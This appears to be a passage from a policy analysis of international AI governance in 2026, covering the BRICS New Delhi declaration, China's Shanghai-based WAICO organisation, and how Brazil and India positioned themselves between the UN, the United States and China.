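The leaders adopted the BRICS declaration on 12 September, with Foreign Minister Mauro Vieira attending for Brazil, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Mauro Vieira chega à 18ª Cúpula do BRICS, em Nova Deli* (2026). The text has 140 paragraphs. Peduzzi (2026), in *Brics*, reports that it covers many subjects, including technology, trade, climate and international security.

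The BRICS leaders committed themselves to "the central role of the UN in the international system", according to the text El Ciudadano published as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). They also deplored attempts to undermine multilateral institutions, including by "deliberately withholding assessed contributions", according to Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). Assessed contributions are the dues UN members must pay, and the criticism plainly fits the United States, which is far behind on its dues. The AI declaration contains nothing like this. But these passages concern the international system as a whole, whereas the 2025 statement gave the UN a central role in AI governance specifically.

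**Sovereignty.** The declaration's opening paragraphs refer to "sovereign equality" and to respect for different national circumstances and systems. Like the single mention of national sovereignty in the AI declaration, this language protects governments from interference but does not address dependence on foreign technology. The 2025 BRICS statement had applied the idea directly to AI, saying that global governance must respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks.

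**Access to technology.** According to Xinhua, the leaders recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development "for all". They also supported further cooperation on AI and digital public infrastructure, a network of start-up incubators and a proposed repository of digital public infrastructure solutions. The repository is a more practical idea than the right to develop AI that the leaders declared in 2025. India already has systems to put in it and Brazil could add its payment system, but shared software would not help with Uganda's shortage of chips.

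**Corporate power** was always the weakest part of Brazil's agenda at BRICS. The 2025 statement called for fair competition without naming a company or setting a limit on size, and Xinhua's summary of the 2026 declaration does not mention technology companies. INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) does warn that AI capability is "concentrated in a few countries and firms", but the academies advise governments and cannot commit them to anything.

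Modi's language had moved closer to Lula's. He told the BRICS leaders that the Global South is among the first to suffer in global crises but has little say in the decisions, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). He wanted it to become a "rule shaper" and called for equal participation in setting international rules for AI. Equal participation could mean a UN process, as Brazil would like, or just a seat for India wherever the rules are made. Equal participation is hard to reconcile with Pax Silica, whose seven founders had settled its text before India joined.

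These texts suggest that India left the UN out of the AI declaration mainly to keep the United States' support. India's joint statement with Brazil in February, which did name the UN, supports this reading.

However, India remained cautious even when the United States was absent. The BRICS declaration criticises unilateral tariffs and sanctions without naming the United States, although American tariffs had hurt several members. Supporting the UN at BRICS is also easy for India, because Washington does not have to accept the result. Brazil needed India's support in negotiations where the United States objected, and the BRICS texts do not show that India would provide it.

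BRICS has also had trouble following up its own decisions, as its members' support for the AI declaration showed. Modi proposed a mechanism to keep initiatives from stalling when the chairmanship changes each year. A secure digital repository would record who is responsible for each decision, its deadline and its progress. If the members included the 2025 statement on AI in the repository, Brazil could at least point to an unfinished task and the government responsible for it.

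Modi also proposed a ten-point roadmap for reforming global governance, covering representation, responsiveness and rule-making. He wants BRICS to finish it before its next summit. China will chair the group in 2027 and so will have considerable influence over the final version.

### China's AI organisation

China proposed an international organisation for AI governance at its World AI Conference in 2025 but did not win formal approval for it then, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organisation, called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

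China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. The agreement says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system.

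Most of the founders are developing countries. Ten are African and 12 are Asian, by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's count. They include at least four of China's partners in BRICS:

- Brazil
- Ethiopia
- Indonesia
- Russia

Other founders include Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos, Cameroon, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia. India hosted the last AI summit, so its absence from all three accounts suggests that it did not sign.

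India probably stayed out partly because it competes with China to supply digital systems to developing countries, and an organisation based in Shanghai would strengthen China. Another likely reason is that Pakistan, which India had fought in May 2025, was a member. Pax Silica was not a formal obstacle, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

Indonesia worked with both China and India. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the WAICO agreement eight days after Modi ended a state visit to Indonesia that produced several digital agreements. Nezar Patria had followed much the same policy in New Delhi, where he met Indian and American companies in the same week.

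Brazil's membership of WAICO needs more explanation because in February Lula had named China's proposed organisation among the forums that could not replace the universality of the UN. WAICO has 29 founders, less than a sixth of the UN's membership, and China will have influence from founding and hosting it. By joining, Brazil also added to the spread of governance initiatives that BRICS leaders had warned about in 2025.

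But Lula had not rejected the Chinese proposal, and joining WAICO does not stop Brazil from arguing for the UN. Guterres's attendance at the signing ceremony made WAICO look less like a rival to the UN, although it did not amount to UN approval. Brazil may also have decided it was better to help shape the organisation from the start, a role it did not have in Pax Silica, than to apply later.

The benefits of membership are still unclear. The Chinese ministry did not mention a budget, voting rules or a first project in its announcement, so WAICO may become a source of training and technology or do little more than hold an annual meeting. Brazil would depend less on American suppliers if the organisation brought it Chinese systems on good terms. But it could also become dependent on Chinese suppliers, whose government hosts the organisation that is meant to discuss the rules.

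The American licence rule for advanced chips has covered Brazil and Indonesia since November. It also applies to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, so it does not appear to be a penalty for joining WAICO.

China continued to promote its approach at BRICS. At an expanded session on 13 September, President Xi Jinping called for faster work on a global system of AI governance, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported. The day before, Modi had asked for equal participation in setting AI rules. Both could agree that developing countries deserve a larger role, but each had reasons to want his own country to organise the effort.

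### India's Global South meeting in New York

India also brings developing countries together in meetings that China does not chair. In September, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar chaired a meeting of "Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends" in New York, alongside the UN General Assembly. He warned that AI must not create new divides and called for closer cooperation among developing countries in response to geopolitical tensions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026).

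The meeting is evidence that India wanted AI on a common agenda for the Global South after its own summit. But almost any government, including the American one, could agree with the warning. It leaves open who would pay for compute in poorer countries and whether technology companies would have to accept new duties.

The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Every UN member can take part, including those, like Uganda and Ghana, that did not endorse the AI declaration. Brazil will have a chance to ask governments for money and commitments to replace the general calls for investment that the co-chairs recorded in Geneva.
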